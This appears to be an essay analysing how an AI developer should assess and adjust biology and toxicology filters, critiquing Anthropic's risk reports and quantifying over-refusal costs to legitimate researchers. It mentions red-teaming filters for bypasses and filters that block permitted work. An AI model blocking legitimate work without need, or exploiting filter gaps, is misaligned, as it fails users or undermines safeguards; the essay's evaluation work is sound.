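For new kinds of biological weapon, the February report relied on the inability argument. It said Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced teams, and listed only continued testing as a protection. By August, Anthropic said its models might significantly help such teams. It had also changed the relevant threshold from significantly helping attackers to "functionally substitut[ing]" for scarce human experts, which it said its models could not do. Changing the threshold just as the models approached it makes the new inability argument less convincing, even though the old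 threshold may have been too vague to be useful. thezvi also worries that the new argument ignores other ways a model could help.

The August report also estimated the risk from new weapons by multiplying probabilities. According to thezvi, it gave each hostile group a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each resulting weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. For ten such groups, the estimated risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range thezvi quotes.

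thezvi considers several of these inputs too low, especially the chance of use, because it has to include accidental release. Even the high figure is only a 2% chance in ten years, so a decade without an attack would barely distinguish it from the low one. The dispute is about the inputs, and a quiet record cannot resolve it. thezvi still finds Anthropic's overall rating of low but not negligible reasonable for now.

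### Loosening a biology filter after a quiet year

Suppose a developer has run a capable model for a year with a filter that blocks most biology questions. Nobody has connected the model to an attack. Scientists are complaining about the filter, and the developer is considering loosening it.

The record shows that the current arrangement does not often cause visible harm. That is almost no reassurance about catastrophes, because a year without attacks is statistically compatible with a rate of up to three a year. Bringing that limit down to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack. The record also covers only the filter that was in place at the time.

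Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the model's help and a 0.5% chance with it. The current filter blocks the model's help in 95% of attempts, and the looser one would block it in 80%.

| Filter | Attempts that get help | Expected attacks a year | Chance of a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.024 | 97.6% |
| Looser | 4 | 0.036 | 96.5% |
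| None | 20 | 0.100 | 90.5% |

Loosening the filter would cause one extra attack every 83 years on average. That could be a serious harm if the attack causes a pandemic, but the developer could not detect the increase from any record it could collect within a few years. The increase would be larger if the looser filter also attracted people whom the stricter one had deterred.

The developer therefore needs evidence about each input.

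| Evidence | How to get it | Result that favours loosening | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Group blocked requests by project and investigate them | Nearly all are coursework and health questions | Several people keep returning to the same dangerous step |
| Bypass rate | Pay testers to attack both filters | Forbidden topics take as long to unlock as before | Newly allowed questions offer a way round the filter |
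| Helpful-only score | Run a closed test on the topics the change would open | The model helps no more than free tools do | The model helps clearly more |
| Staged release | Give vetted scientists the looser version first | Experts reading the logs find little they would keep from the public | They find answers that would help an attacker |

Risk assessments should start with the helpful-only score, because it can be enough to judge the risk of some topics. If the model explains blood tests no better than free tools do, letting it explain them adds almost no risk, however many attackers there are. But a low number of attempts does not by itself justify opening virus redesign to everyone if the model is much better at it than any other tool, since the filter may be keeping that number low.

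A staged release is a good way to learn how useful the looser version is and which harmless requests it still blocks. It cannot show what attackers would do, because vetting is meant to keep them out. If a thousand vetted scientists cause no harm in three months, that is a reason to give more vetted scientists access, but a much weaker reason to give it to the public. The developer should also decide in advance which findings would make it restore the old filter, because it can do that within hours but cannot take back answers the model has already given.

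Anthropic followed much of this approach when it changed Fable 5's biology filter in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked that the retrained version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. It did not cite a lack of incidents to justify the change. Anthropic opened only everyday topics to everyone and planned to give vetted professional biologists wider access. That division is defensible, although Anthropic did not publish helpful-only scores for the topics it opened.

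### A filter with no evidence behind it

The opposite case is a developer that has filtered toxicology questions on an older model for three years and has no evidence that the filter prevented anything. Removing the filter feels risky because any later poisoning would look like the developer's fault. The developer can easily overlook the harm of keeping it, since the people whose legitimate questions it blocks are scattered and mostly unknown to the company.

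Assessors can estimate what safeguards cost legitimate users. Suppose a filter blocks 30,000 legitimate sessions a month. The fallback model does well enough in 80% of them, and the user loses 15 minutes in each of the rest. That comes to 1,500 hours a month, or 18,000 a year, about the working time of ten people. At $60 an hour, the filter costs its users about $1.1 million a year.

This leaves out research that nobody starts because the tool is unreliable. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom components that sharply lower blood pressure, and a broad toxicology filter would interrupt that kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that the blocks remaining after August make Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

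Comparing this cost with the worst possible outcome would justify almost any filter. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A filter costing $1.1 million a year would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 15 million. No one can measure a change that small, so a developer could always claim it. A pandemic is also the wrong comparison for a toxicology filter, because poisons do not spread from person to person.

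A better way to decide whether to keep the filter is to run blocked requests on a helpful-only version of the model in a closed test and compare the answers with those from free tools, including current open-weight models. After three years, the free models may well be better. If they are, the developer should remove the filter, which prevents little because anyone it blocks can get the same help elsewhere.

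The developer should keep the filter on topics where the old model still gives attackers something they cannot easily find elsewhere, and narrow it on other topics. On topics where the worst outcome is minor, it can also pick a random 1% of sessions in which the filter flags requests without blocking them. Reviewers could then see what users do with the answers, which they cannot learn from blocked sessions.
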